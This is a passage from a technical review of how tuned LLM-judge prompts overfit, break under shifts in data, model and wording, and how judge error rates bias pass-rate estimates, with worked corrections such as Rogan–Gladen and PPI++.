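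AutoRefine can filter out such labels, although the main experiment didn't need it to. A second language model, called the teacher, reads each feedback item and its label, and drops the item if nothing in the judge's input explains the label. Shahidi and colleagues tested the teacher by reversing a quarter of the labels in another data set, which recorded whether staff had merged or abandoned an agent's changes. The teacher reduced the share of wrong labels from 24.9% to 20.4%. It was much better at spotting good changes labelled as failures than failures labelled as good.

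The decision to merge or abandon a change is closer to a human label than a software test is. The team used such decisions to retune a judge for one of Meta's agents. On 17 fresh changes, the retuned judge got three more right than the older prompt did, and its pi rose from 0.16 to 0.51, with a confidence interval for the gain of 0.00 to 0.74. The older prompt remained better on older changes.

It is hard to say why rewriting the rubric worked here and not for Wahi. Shahidi and colleagues had more items to learn from, a correct solution to compare with, and a verdict with two possible values instead of five. Their original prompt may also have had more room for improvement.

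### Searches against published prompts

Wen and colleagues provide the broadest test of tuned judges on human labels. They used half of each of five data sets to choose prompts and the other half to test them. The data sets contain human ratings of summaries, dialogue, stories and short descriptions, with 360 to 1,600 texts in each. They ran a separate prompt search for each of the 18 qualities rated.

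The table gives the average rank correlation with human ratings on the test halves. CloserLook is a published, human-written prompt under which the judge writes an analysis before giving its rating. The stepwise search changes one setting at a time and keeps the best option. The greedy search tries random changes to the current best prompt.

| Judge prompt | Use of human labels | Ratings averaged per text | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-14B |
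|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench prompt, the starting point | None | 1 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| CloserLook | None | 20 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| CloserLook with graded examples | Examples only | 1 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| CloserLook with graded examples | Examples only | 20 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Stepwise search, 21 trials | Half of each data set | 1 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| Greedy search, 71 trials | Half of each data set | 1 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
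| HPSS, 71 trials | Half of each data set | 1 | 0.54 | 0.51 |

HPSS did better on average than every human-written prompt, even those that averaged 20 ratings. When only a tenth of each data set was used for selection (160 summaries or 36 dialogue responses), Qwen's correlation with the human labels fell slightly but was still higher than with the human-written prompts. Wen and colleagues also used the chosen prompts to judge the same quality in a different data set, where the prompts beat the MT-Bench prompt in all eight cases and the CloserLook prompt with examples in seven. This suggests that the prompts had not merely fitted their validation items, probably because HPSS can only combine general settings.

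This is good evidence for using human labels to choose a prompt, but not for automating the choice. The human-written prompts were general ones from earlier papers, not tuned for these 18 qualities. They were written without hundreds of labels from each data set or 71 attempts at each quality. The stepwise search is simple enough to do by hand, and it achieved more than half of HPSS's improvement over the starting prompt. The comparison between HPSS and the greedy search is much fairer, because both had the same labels, settings and number of trials.

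The advantage was smaller when the judge chose the better of two answers. Qwen's average accuracy on three benchmarks was 72.5% with the starting prompt, 76.7% with the best human-written one, 79.1% with the stepwise search and 80.5% with HPSS. On one benchmark, three searches all reached 84.7%, and the best prompt differed from the starting prompt in only one setting. Wen and colleagues suggest that people have already refined prompts for this kind of comparison quite well.

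Zhen and colleagues tested their active-sampling method on the same set of summaries and on answers from a health-coaching chatbot. They held out 40% of each data set for testing and averaged results over five runs. Rewriting the prompt in response to human labels reduced the judge's error on the test items, whichever method selected the items to label. Active sampling reached the same accuracy with about 16% of the training items labeled as the other methods did with 32% to 50%.

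The study's only untuned prompt was very basic. For summaries, it specified a scale of 0 to 5 and gave no criteria, while the human scores ran from 1 to 5. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from learning the human scale, which an expert would have known from the start. Because the study measured squared error, correcting the scale would improve the result even if the judge's ranking of the summaries stayed the same. The study compares ways of choosing items to label and doesn't include a prompt written by an expert who had the same labels.

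In some of Zhen and colleagues' experiments, test error rose again in later rounds. They attribute this to overfitting and recommend stopping early. Developers who do so need separate labels to decide when to stop.

### Teams that found optimizers wanting

In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) tested judges on pairs of short stories from Reddit, counting the story with clearly more upvotes as the better one. They wrote about six prompt templates by hand and used 500 validation pairs to choose among them. They reported that automatic optimizers such as TextGrad, which revises a prompt using a language model's written criticism, produced worse prompts.

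Some of the hand-written templates contain questions about imagery, tension or originality, while others contain a direct question about which story would get more upvotes on Reddit. A person who knows where the labels came from can write that question at once, but an optimizer might have to infer it from the stories.

Selecting a template also carried fairly little risk of overfitting. If the six templates were equally good, with an accuracy of about 70%, the winner's validation score would be only one to three points too high. The best judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, later agreed with 73% of the labels on 2,480 newer pairs. But Fein and colleagues don't report scores for the optimizers' prompts or how many labels or trials the optimizers had. The remark is a useful warning that an optimizer can fail on a subjective task, but it doesn't show that hand-written prompts are generally better.

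Snowflake's *Eval-Guided Optimization of LLM Judges for the RAG Triad* reports the same problem and a way around it. The company's engineers tried to improve judges for systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, but optimizers from DSPy and TextGrad failed to do so with their standard settings. The examples that DSPy added to the prompts didn't seem to help on new inputs, and TextGrad's criticisms of different errors conflicted with each other.

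One judge, which checked whether the documents supported a statement, was passing too many unsupported ones. The engineers then picked a part of the data where this error was especially common and had TextGrad penalise it heavily. The resulting prompt had two new sentences, one asking for clear evidence before a high score and one asking the judge to consider indirect evidence. On 11,000 held-out statements, the number of unsupported statements the judge passed fell from 2,504 to 1,088, while the number of supported ones it rejected rose only from 561 to 624.

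With 11,000 statements, sampling error is negligible. The team apparently used the original prompt's results on the same statements to decide which error to target, but one broad decision could add very little bias. It is harder to rule out that the new instructions mainly made the judge stricter, and that raising the score needed to pass might have produced part of the same gain. Shahidi and colleagues tested this possibility for their judge, but Snowflake reports no such test.

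Snowflake's two other judges improved less. F1 rose from 0.62 to 0.64 for the judge of retrieved-text relevance and from 0.75 to 0.79 for the judge of answer relevance, compared with 0.72 to 0.81 for the first judge. The figures for these two judges are also weaker evidence because they apparently cover each full data set, including the items used for tuning.

### Automated against manual design

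The evidence for automated tuning consists of several comparisons, each with a different mismatch between the two sides.

| Study | Automated side | Manual side | Test on fresh items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Half of each data set, up to 71 trials per quality | General published prompts, not tuned on these labels | Yes, the other half |
| Zhen and colleagues | Up to 15 rewrites, with labels for up to half the training items | A basic starting prompt | Yes, 40% of each data set |
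| Shahidi and colleagues | 212 labels and up to five rounds | The original prompt, with and without a tuned threshold | Yes, 85 changes with 13 failures |
| Fein and colleagues | Several optimizers, labels and trials not stated | About six templates and 500 labelled pairs | Only for the hand-written prompts |
| Snowflake | TextGrad, directed by engineers | The company's existing prompt | Yes, 11,000 statements for one judge |

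These studies support only the claim that an automated search with a hundred or more labels can beat a prompt that nobody has tuned for the task. None of them gave an expert and an optimizer the same labels and a similar amount of time, then tested both prompts on fresh items. An expert who spent a day with the same labels might do as well as the optimizer or better. We can't use the hand-tuned Honeycomb judge to check this, because its agreement figure comes from the tuning process.

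These failures don't show whether automated or manual tuning is better. Wahi's loop selected a prompt with no rubric, an error that a person reading the prompt would have noticed at once. But a person can write a sensible rule for a real mistake, such as a cap on the score for memory leaks, and find that the judge is no more accurate overall.

The automated successes also depended on human decisions. Wen and colleagues chose the available settings, Shahidi and colleagues required balanced edits, and Snowflake's engineers decided which error mattered most. For a team with a few dozen labels, the most defensible approach is to have an expert write the criteria and a program compare a few prompt versions, including the expert's original. The evidence gives little reason to expect a long, undirected search on the same labels to do better.

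## Why do tuned judge prompts fail when the data, the model or the wording changes?

Testing a judge prompt on a random held-out set of answers from the shop's March chats removes the winner's curse, but it only shows how well the prompt does on new answers of the same kind. It can't show what happens when the questions, the model or the prompt's wording changes. A larger held-out set from March would just measure the March accuracy more precisely.

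Suppose the shop's untuned prompt is right on 86% of answers about refunds and 80% of answers about subscriptions. The March chats are all about refunds, so tuning adds detailed refund rules. The tuned prompt is right on 94% of refund answers, but the judge misapplies the new rules to subscriptions and is right on only 60% of those answers. A clean held-out set from March correctly shows an eight-point gain. If subscriptions later make up 40% of chats, the tuned prompt's accuracy is 80% and the untuned prompt's is 84%. The tuned prompt is less accurate overall once subscriptions exceed about 29% of chats.

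Accuracy may drop after a change because the new answers are harder for any prompt, so a drop alone doesn't prove that tuning made the judge brittle. To find out, the shop has to test the untuned prompt under the same change and compare the two drops. Here accuracy falls by about 14 points with the tuned prompt and about two with the untuned one, so tuning accounts for roughly 11 or 12 points of the drop. Few studies of judge prompts include this comparison.

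### New data

In Kleinkop and colleagues' *PromptOps* experiments, a judge graded a stream of 500 turns from e-commerce chatbot conversations, which people had already rated from 1 to 5. A program retuned the prompt after turns 20, 50, 95, 163, 265 and 417, using only turns that the judge had already graded. After turn 214, the researchers abruptly changed the mix of high and low human ratings. The judge also graded the same turns with the original, untuned prompt.

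The study covers five optimizers, used alone or in sequence. They are GEPA; SIMBA, which adds rules or graded examples to the prompt; the rubric method, which picks the best of twelve new rubrics and the current prompt; and two methods that search for a good set of graded examples in different ways. After a first round of tests, the study ran six configurations for each of two judge models on the streams with a shift. The table shows how much tuning reduced the judge's average error compared with the untuned prompt. Each figure is the median of three runs, and a negative figure means that tuning made the judge worse.

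| Method, judge model and type of stream | Before the shift (164–214) | After the shift (215–265) | After one retuning (266–417) | After two retunings (418–500) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large rubric, Gemma 4, Low-First | +59.2% | −11.0% | +16.0% | +38.6% |
| Large example search, Gemma 4, Low-First | +39.7% | +39.5% | +33.8% | +32.1% |
| GEPA, GPT-5.4-nano, Low-First | +52.8% | +1.1% | +16.5% | +16.3% |
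| Medium rubric, GPT-5.4-nano, Split | +55.2% | −77.7% | −106.4% | +35.8% |
| GEPA, GPT-5.4-nano, Split | +46.4% | −9.2% | −10.4% | +26.6% |
| Medium rubric, GPT-5.4-nano, Easy | +1.3% | +27.4% | +24.4% | +30.7% |

In the first row, the tuned prompt's average error rose from 0.34 to 1.04 points on the five-point scale. The percentages imply that the untuned prompt's error rose only from about 0.83 to 0.94. The new turns were therefore slightly harder, but most of the increase in error was specific to the tuned prompt.

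The winner's curse can't explain the 59% gain before the shift. The program had last retuned the prompt after turn 163, so turns 164 to 214 were a clean held-out set, and the tuned prompt did very well on them. Over the next 51 turns, it did worse than no tuning.

Kleinkop and colleagues say that the reversal is consistent with a prompt too specialised to the earlier feedback, but that their experiments don't establish overfitting as the cause. Tuning may have fitted the prompt to a real pattern in the earlier turns. If most of those turns deserved a low score, for instance, a rubric that gives low scores in doubtful cases would also reduce the error on new turns from that period. It would fail only when high scores became common, and more labels from the earlier period would not have prevented that.

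Retuning eventually helped, but on the Split stream the first attempt made the medium rubric's results even worse. This is probably because the program validates new prompts on the turns that guided the previous round. After turn 265, it therefore chose prompts by their scores on turns 96 to 163, all from before the shift, so a rubric suited to the new turns had little chance of being chosen. The next retuning used turns 164 to 265 for validation, half of which came after the shift, and the rubric recovered. The choice of validation turns can't fully explain the first failure, because the large rubric on the Low-First stream had the same schedule and improved after the first retuning.

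In a small follow-up on the Low-First stream, the program reacted faster to errors by retuning the medium rubric whenever the average error over 20 turns reached 0.4 points. This lowered the average error over the whole stream to 0.47, from 0.53 on the fixed schedule. But the program had a human rating for every turn as soon as the judge had graded it, which a team would not have in practice.

The example search gained less than the rubric before the shift but lost almost nothing after it. No reversal occurred on the Easy stream. With only three runs per stream type and about 50 turns on either side of the shift, these results are too noisy to rank the methods. They show, however, that a large gain on fresh items can reverse within the next 51 turns.

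Meta's code judge is a second example. Shahidi and colleagues first tuned its prompt on changes from an earlier version of the agent's workflow, then retuned it on more recent ones. The new prompt agreed better with the outcomes of current changes, but on 16 older ones Scott's pi fell from 0.50 to −0.02. The old prompt was right on 12 of the 16 and the new one on eight, no better than chance. The older changes were of a different kind, with three optimization workflows producing 12 of them but only three of the 17 current changes in the test.

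Each prompt did better on the kind of change used to tune it, as one would expect if tuning had specialised both, but the samples are very small. Even if the new prompt misjudged four older changes that the old prompt got right, and the reverse never happened, a sign test would give a p-value of 0.13. Because both prompts were tuned, the comparison can't show whether either was worse than an untuned prompt on the other's data. The team had little reason to keep the old prompt, since the agent now produces few changes of the older kind.

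The answers can also change because the chatbot improves. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) studies judges tuned on labelled examples by adjusting their weights rather than their prompts. Judges trained on answers from strong models were less accurate on answers from weak models, but about as accurate there as judges trained on weak models' answers. Tuning a prompt changes a judge much less than training its weights, so the effect could be smaller for tuned prompts.

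Tuned prompts don't always fail on new data. Wen and colleagues' HPSS prompts, for example, still worked. HPSS chooses among general settings, while the rubric method in *PromptOps* can write whatever criteria fit recent turns. That difference could explain why the HPSS prompts transferred better, but no study has tested both methods on the same shift.

### A new judge model

A judge prompt is partly a set of corrections for one model's mistakes. If the shop's model often passes answers that leave out the refund deadline, the developer might add "be very strict about missing deadlines". A model that already checks for deadlines could apply the same instruction too strictly and fail answers that imply the deadline clearly enough. The drop that Kochelka and colleagues saw only in DeepSeek, the model used for tuning, is consistent with this explanation.

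OpenAI similarly warns in its GPT-4.1 guide that prompts optimized for other models may not work immediately, because GPT-4.1 follows explicit instructions more closely and infers unstated rules less strongly. *Prompt Migration* (2025) quotes this warning in describing how a company moved its search application to newer models. The application used task prompts, but a judge prompt full of exceptions is exposed to the same problem.

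The same addition to a prompt can also help one model more than another. In *Who judges the judges?*, Dussert (2026) tested four small models as judges of whether chatbot responses met legal and safety requirements such as privacy and human oversight. The judges answered four yes-or-no questions about each response. Adding five labelled examples per requirement changed their agreement with the reference answers as follows.

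| Judge model | Change in agreement |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | +11.8 points |
| Phi-4-mini | +8.3 points |
| Mistral 7B | +5.1 points |
| Qwen3 1.7B | −0.2 points |

With the examples, Qwen's agreement rose by 43.7 points on responses to attempts to hijack the chatbot's instructions and fell by 30 points on human oversight. These changes offset each other in the overall result, so a team that looked only at the average would conclude that the examples had no effect.

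The test covered 44 responses, about nine for each requirement. Dussert puts the uncertainty for a single requirement at 15 points either way, or closer to 30 after allowing for the similarity of questions about the same response, so the changes for single requirements are very rough. If the examples came from the same collection as the test responses, some of the gains could also come from judges copying answers from the examples. But the study includes each judge's results without the examples, so readers can compare the effect of adding them across models.

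The search method may also affect how much results vary between judge models. *SPLICE* (2026) compares ways of optimizing a scoring rubric for six judge models. When the program wrote several rubrics and kept the best, the correlation with human scores had a standard deviation of 0.166 across models. For two methods that refined several rubrics over repeated rounds, the standard deviation was 0.033 and 0.046. These are validation scores, so they don't show how well the rubrics would do on new answers.

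In tests of task prompts, a gain on one model did not reliably predict gains on others. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) tuned prompts for solving chess puzzles, then tried each prompt on seven other models. The prompt tuned on Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite had the largest gain on its own model but made five of the other seven worse. A prompt tuned on a different model improved all seven models it was tried on. The puzzles stayed the same, so a change in the data can't explain the difference.

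### New versions of the same model

Teams often have to change models. Commercial models are retired roughly every 12 months, according to *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026), which describes how one company moves its products to new models. A team that keeps its prompt and passing score may assume that a newer version of the same model will grade at least as well.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) describes an update in which that assumption failed. A pipeline scored proposals with Mistral-Small 3.1 and selected the top 30%. Switching to version 3.2 with the same prompt and threshold changed 59% of the selected group, compared with about 70% if the new group had been chosen at random. The new version gave 93% of proposals the same score, leaving almost no basis for ranking them.

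Other updates have smaller effects, and some are improvements. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested five updates on essay scoring, with a preregistered hypothesis that an update would make a judge harsher or more lenient without changing its agreement with human raters. Harshness changed in all five cases, but agreement also changed in most of them. Agreement, measured by quadratic-weighted kappa, rose by 0.03 to 0.06 (90% confidence intervals throughout) from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5, then fell by 0.09 to 0.13 from 4.5 to 4.6. It rose by 0.12 to 0.17 for Amazon's Nova, fell very slightly for Claude Opus and showed no clear change for Llama. The judges ran on a hosted service, so changes in the surrounding software may have contributed.

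*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found mostly small changes in accuracy when the judge model changed. None of nine comparisons between successive MiniMax models showed a reliable difference, and the largest difference was 2.2 points. But moving from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next size raised accuracy on one benchmark from 46% to 62%. No judge was best on every data set.

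These version studies show that a team should expect the judge to change when the model is updated, but not that tuning makes the change worse, because they don't compare a tuned prompt with an untuned one across the same update. The effects of a model change are fairly easy to catch, since the shop can run its old held-out answers through the new model and compare the verdicts with the labels it already has. To check the judge on a new kind of question, the shop needs new labels.

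### Prompts tuned to please a judge

The model also changes when developers tune a *task prompt* to raise one judge's scores for its answers, then use a different judge. *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization* (Elganayni, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied this with questions from Swiss law exams. The study used ProTeGi to tune the instructions for answering, not the judge's prompt, with feedback from either a lenient judge (Qwen3-32B) or a strict one (DeepSeek-V3).

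They used 60 questions for feedback, 240 for validation and 2,541 for testing. Both judges then scored the answers to the test questions. The table shows the gain over the exam benchmark's own prompt, in points out of 100, averaged across four answering models.

| | Gain with the lenient judge | Gain with the strict judge |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt tuned with the lenient judge | 5.7 | 6.7 |
| Prompt tuned with the strict judge | 3.1 | 4.2 |

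Prompts tuned with the lenient judge transferred better. For the largest Qwen model, they gained 12.1 points under the strict judge, while prompts tuned with the strict judge gained 5.8 points under the lenient one. Elganayni and colleagues conclude that strict feedback made the prompts overfit to a particular judge. They cite narrow rules in the resulting prompts, such as a warning against moving from one named article of the criminal code to two others.

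On average, the prompts tuned with the lenient judge scored about 2.5 points higher under *both* judges. Under the strict judge, they beat the prompts tuned for it on three of the four answering models. If prompts had fitted the taste of the judge used for tuning, each should have had an advantage with that judge. Strict feedback seems instead to have produced weaker prompts in general, perhaps because those prompts overfitted the feedback questions. There was only one tuning run for each combination, so the difference could also be due to chance in those searches.

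### New wording

Developers often edit a prompt after tuning it. They may translate it, add a sentence about a new policy or change the output format for another program. These edits can change the judge's verdicts even if the prompt still asks for the same thing.

*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) measured the effect of rewording instructions, using 25 judges and 880 items. In one pair of instructions, the first asked "Is this statement factually correct?" and the second asked "Is the following statement accurate?" Judges can change their verdicts even when the wording stays the same, so the study also ran each instruction twice. The loss caused by rewording is a judge's agreement with itself on identical prompts minus its agreement across the two wordings. The table shows the average loss.

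| Task | Loss of agreement |
|---|---|
| Rate a summary's coherence from 1 to 5 | 18.1 points |
| Decide whether a statement is true | 5.7 points |
| Choose the response that people preferred | 4.5 points |
| Choose the more relevant passage | 3.4 points |

Only the first two losses were reliably larger than two points once the researchers allowed for similarities between models from the same company. Some individual judges had much larger losses. Claude Haiku gave the same coherence score on 99.8% of summaries when the prompt was identical, but on only 79.2% after rewording.

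Subtracting ordinary noise can make an erratic judge look stable. DeepSeek V4 Flash gave the same coherence score on only 67% of summaries when the prompt was identical and on 62% when it was reworded. That five-point drop is smaller than Haiku's, but DeepSeek is the less reliable judge. For this reason, Bellibatlu and colleagues excluded results from their averages if a judge agreed with itself less than 90% of the time.

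Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, report a larger effect with five wordings of each prompt. Agreement (kappa) was 0.89 between runs with identical wording. Across different wordings, the headline figure was 0.24, although the paper's breakdown by task and model averages 0.40. By comparison, kappa drops by about 0.09 to 0.11 when people follow reworded instructions. Judges were more consistent on tasks with concrete criteria, such as whether an answer was correct, than on ratings of dialogue.

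Oddly, the new wordings barely changed the judges' correlation with human scores. On the three data sets with public human ratings, the best wording beat the original by at most 0.02. This is possible because two prompts can make equally many mistakes on different items, so an average score can hide many changed verdicts. (Changed verdicts can still matter, and on one task they often changed the ranking of the models under evaluation.)

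The winner's curse is weaker when the candidate prompts make the same mistakes. The results of Subasic and colleagues suggest that a developer can't assume reworded prompts will make the same mistakes just because they mean the same thing.

Smaller studies show that wording can also reverse pairwise verdicts. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) compared two prompts on ten questions, with two judges running each prompt 20 times per question. The majority verdict changed between prompts in five of the 20 judge-question pairs. One prompt added step-by-step instructions, so the comparison tested slightly more than rewording.

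### Order and format

The order of the answers can matter more than the instructions. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four small judges compared pairs of answers in both orders. Swapping the order changed 32% to 50% of their verdicts on JudgeBench and 17% to 38% on MT-Bench. On a sample of 100 pairs, swapping changed 19 to 47 verdicts, while repeating the original order changed none. A shop that always puts its new chatbot's answer first could therefore tune a prompt that works only with that order.

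The order of the questions in a prompt matters too. In Dussert's tests, Phi-4-mini seemed stable when the four questions were reversed, as its agreement rose by only 2.6 points. In a third order, its agreement was 11.2 points below the original, and on privacy it fell from 77.5% to 52.5%. One successful reordering is therefore weak evidence that order doesn't matter. Mistral 7B had the same overall agreement in all three orders, but it was the least accurate judge, at 51.5%.

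Changing the answer format caused a different failure. When Dussert had small models choose between options A and B, they tended to choose A regardless of the response. An optimizer that tests only one format would not reveal this dependence on format.

### Examples with too many passes

The choice of graded examples can change a judge's standard even when its written instructions stay the same. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) tested this in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, using Llama 3.1 8B to accept or reject answers to questions about videos. The judge's prompt contained four graded examples, and the researchers changed only those, keeping the same 200 answers from each of two data sets. The table shows the results on the first data set, NExT-QA, for which human reviewers accepted 56.5% of answers.

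| Examples: accepted and rejected | Answers the judge accepted | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 58.0% | 33 | 30 | 68.5% |
| 2 and 2, first set | 55.5% | 40 | 42 | 59.0% |
| 2 and 2, second set | 55.0% | 33 | 36 | 65.5% |
| 3 and 1 | 86.0% | 66 | 7 | 63.5% |

With three accepted examples, the judge accepted almost 30 percentage points more answers than people did. Three rejected examples had no comparable effect in the other direction. On the full test sets, the skew towards acceptance raised the video system's measured accuracy by 26.8 points on NExT-QA and 15.6 points on the second data set, MSVD-QA, compared with the other example sets. In those runs the system also had the examples when writing its answers, so the results on fixed answers are better evidence of how the examples affect the judge.

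The judge was more accurate with the skewed examples than with the first balanced set, 63.5% to 59.0%, and the same happened on MSVD-QA. A search that compared only those two sets by accuracy would therefore have chosen the skewed one.

The shop could easily create this imbalance by accident. Of its 60 labelled answers, 51 are passes, so if it picked four at random as examples, there would be a 90% chance that at least three were passes. An optimizer that draws examples from the same labels runs the same risk unless it balances them.

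This test used one small judge and only one acceptance-skewed set per data set. That set also had a different mix of question types, though Ahmad and colleagues give good reasons to doubt that this caused such a large change. Even with balanced examples, the judge was inaccurate, with a kappa of only 0.17 to 0.36 against human reviewers.

### Which failures come from tuning?

Most of the evidence on wording comes from untuned prompts. It shows that judges are sensitive to wording, but it can't show whether tuning makes them more sensitive. The table lists the comparisons each main study allows.

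| Study | What changed | Prompt tested | Comparison available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kleinkop and colleagues | Data | Tuned judge prompts | Untuned prompt on the same turns |
| Shahidi and colleagues | Data | Two tuned judge prompts | No untuned prompt |
| Dussert, graded examples | Judge model | Judge prompt with examples added | Same prompt without examples |
| *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* | Model version | One fixed judge prompt | Old version only |
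| Elganayni and colleagues | Judge that scores the answers | Tuned task prompts | Benchmark's own task prompt |
| Bellibatlu and colleagues | Wording | Untuned judge prompts | Identical prompt run again |
| Subasic and colleagues | Wording | Untuned judge prompts | Identical prompt run again |
| Ahmad and colleagues | Graded examples | Judge prompts with different examples | Balanced examples |

Only *PromptOps* compares tuned and untuned judge prompts before and after the same change in data. Its results are good evidence that tuning can make a judge more brittle, but not good evidence that overfitting is the cause. Dussert's study shows that the benefit of adding examples depends on the model, but it doesn't tune a prompt on one judge and then test it on another.

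It is unclear whether tuning makes a judge prompt more sensitive to rewording, because none of these studies reworded both a tuned prompt and its untuned starting point and compared how much performance each lost on the same fresh answers. A search keeps the exact phrasing that scored best, so a paraphrase could lose some of the gain, especially if the phrasing corrected one model's tendencies. But tuning can also replace a vague instruction with concrete criteria, and judges in the *Prompt Lottery* study were steadier on tasks with concrete criteria.

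## How do a tuned judge's errors reach the conclusions drawn from it?

A team usually tunes a judge to find out how often a chatbot gives acceptable answers, or whether a new version is better than the old one. For these questions, the direction of the judge's mistakes matters more than their number. If the judge wrongly fails five acceptable answers and wrongly passes five bad ones, the mistakes cancel out and the pass rate is still correct, whereas ten mistakes in the same direction put the number of passes off by ten.

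### Two judges, two findings

Kochelka and colleagues tuned their judge to find out whether language models report facts less faithfully when the facts contradict what the models learned in training. Nine models wrote sentences from true facts and from altered versions with wrong names, places or dates. The researchers measured the penalty for altered facts, which is how much lower those sentences scored for faithfulness on the five-point scale.

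DeepSeek's scores gave a penalty of 0.177 and Kimi's gave 0.049 on the same sentences. DeepSeek was the judge whose agreement with people had fallen on held-out labels. Its scores alone would have supported the claim that models resist facts they believe to be false, but Kimi's penalty was only about 1% of the scale. DeepSeek's agreement on the tuning labels did not reveal this problem, since 81% of its scores there were within one point of the human score.

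Kimi was biased too. On the 648 labelled texts, it scored sentences about true facts 0.35 points higher than people did, but sentences about altered facts only 0.16 points higher. This 0.19-point difference is almost four times the penalty measured with Kimi's scores. Subtracting it would turn the penalty into a small advantage, but the labelled texts included unusually many poor ones, so the correction may not apply to the rest, and even the direction of the true effect is uncertain.

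The DeepSeek finding also depended on the judge prompt. In a check on the 540 tuning texts, the researchers added one line to the prompt labeling the facts as true, altered or fictional. DeepSeek's scores rose by 0.25 points for altered facts and hardly changed for true ones, a shift larger than the penalty.

### Equal agreement, unequal errors

Suppose the shop uses its judge to compare two chatbots that are equally good.

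| Per 100 answers | Old chatbot | New chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Truly acceptable | 90 | 90 |
| Acceptable, but failed by the judge | 8 | 3 |
| Bad, but passed by the judge | 2 | 7 |
| Agreement with human labels | 90% | 90% |
| Judge's pass rate | 84% | 94% |

The judge agrees with people equally often on both chatbots, yet the new one appears ten points better. Tuning could cause this gap if all the labeled answers came from the old chatbot, because the prompt would describe the old chatbot's typical failures and miss the new one's. No study covered here has measured that effect directly.

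Epidemiologists have long dealt with the same problem in medical tests that are more accurate for one group than another. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) explains that the bias in a comparison depends on the difference in signed error between the groups, not on overall accuracy. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) points out that grading more answers only makes the biased conclusion more precise. With 10,000 answers from each chatbot, the shop's false ten-point gain would have a margin of error below one point.

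Unequal errors can arise without any tuning. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overstate the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because they accept wrong answers they would have given themselves. They also understate the accuracy of stronger models. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) describes another cause. A new version of an AI agent may solve tasks whose solutions are harder to recognise, so the judge rejects more of the new version's good work even if it treats both versions alike on any given task.

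### Correcting a pass rate

If a team knows how often its judge makes each kind of mistake, it can work backwards from the judge's pass rate to the true one. Let θ be the true pass rate, p the judge's pass rate, a the share of acceptable answers that the judge passes, and f the share of failures that it catches. (Papers on this correction usually count a pass as positive, so they call a the sensitivity and f the specificity.)

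The judge passes a share a of the acceptable answers and a share 1 − f of the bad ones, so

p = θa + (1 − θ)(1 − f)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + f − 1) / (a + f − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, from a 1978 paper on disease screening. Its denominator, Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that passes good and bad answers equally often.

Suppose 90% of the shop's answers are acceptable, and the judge passes 85% of those and rejects 80% of the rest. It passes 0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 78.5% of all answers. The correction gives (0.785 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.65 = 90%, the true share of acceptable answers.

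Now suppose the shop takes the two rates from its validation set, where tuning has inflated them to 95% and 90%. The corrected pass rate is (0.785 + 0.90 − 1) / 0.85, or about 81%. The correction has removed less than a fifth of the error, but the shop now believes the figure is unbiased. If tuning had inflated only the first rate, the result would be 78%, slightly worse than no correction. In this example, the validation set overstates the judge's overall agreement by ten points, which is within the range Hu and Tang found for task prompts with 64 validation items.

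Dividing by J also magnifies any error in the numerator. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied the correction to a data set with only three human labels of one kind, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

### Using a small human sample

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval for the corrected pass rate. With many judged answers, its width depends on how precisely the human labels measure a and f, and on J. The main alternative is *prediction-powered inference* (PPI), which doesn't need the two rates. It takes the judge's pass rate on all answers and adds the average difference between the human and judge verdicts on the labelled ones. A refined version, PPI++, is

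estimate = human pass rate on labelled answers + λ × (judge's pass rate on unlabelled answers − judge's pass rate on labelled answers)

Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, while setting it to 0 ignores the judge. PPI++ uses the value that minimises the variance, about 0.35 in the shop's case. The table shows approximate 95% margins of error, assuming the shop has 60 fresh, randomly chosen labels and thousands of judged answers.

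| Method | Margin |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | ±14 points |
| PPI | ±10 points |
| Human labels alone | ±8 points |
| PPI++ | ±7 points |

Two of the three corrections are less precise than using the human labels alone. PPI++ is slightly more precise, and the judge adds about as much information as 17 more human labels would.

In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) found the same ranking of the corrections on real data. They estimated how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three other models, using 41 to 49 human labels per comparison. The 90% intervals were 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan–Gladen, 35 to 44 with PPI and 27 to 30 with PPI++. In some comparisons, the uncorrected interval missed the true rate every time. But the human labels alone would give an interval of roughly 23 to 26 points, so these weak judges seem to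 have added little or nothing. Similarly, when Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on human preferences, none made the Rogan–Gladen estimate more precise than the same number of human labels alone, though one did on an easier benchmark.

Rogan–Gladen has an advantage when the true pass rate changes after labelling. Suppose the shop's rate falls from 90% to 80% and the judge's two error rates stay the same. The judge now passes 72% of answers. With the old labels, Rogan–Gladen correctly gives 80%, but PPI gives 83.5% and PPI++ about 88%. PPI++ is the most precise method here because it relies heavily on the human labels, but this also keeps its estimate closer to the old pass rate. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen because it can correct for such a change, but it fails if the new answers also change the judge's error rates.

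### Judges that agree too readily

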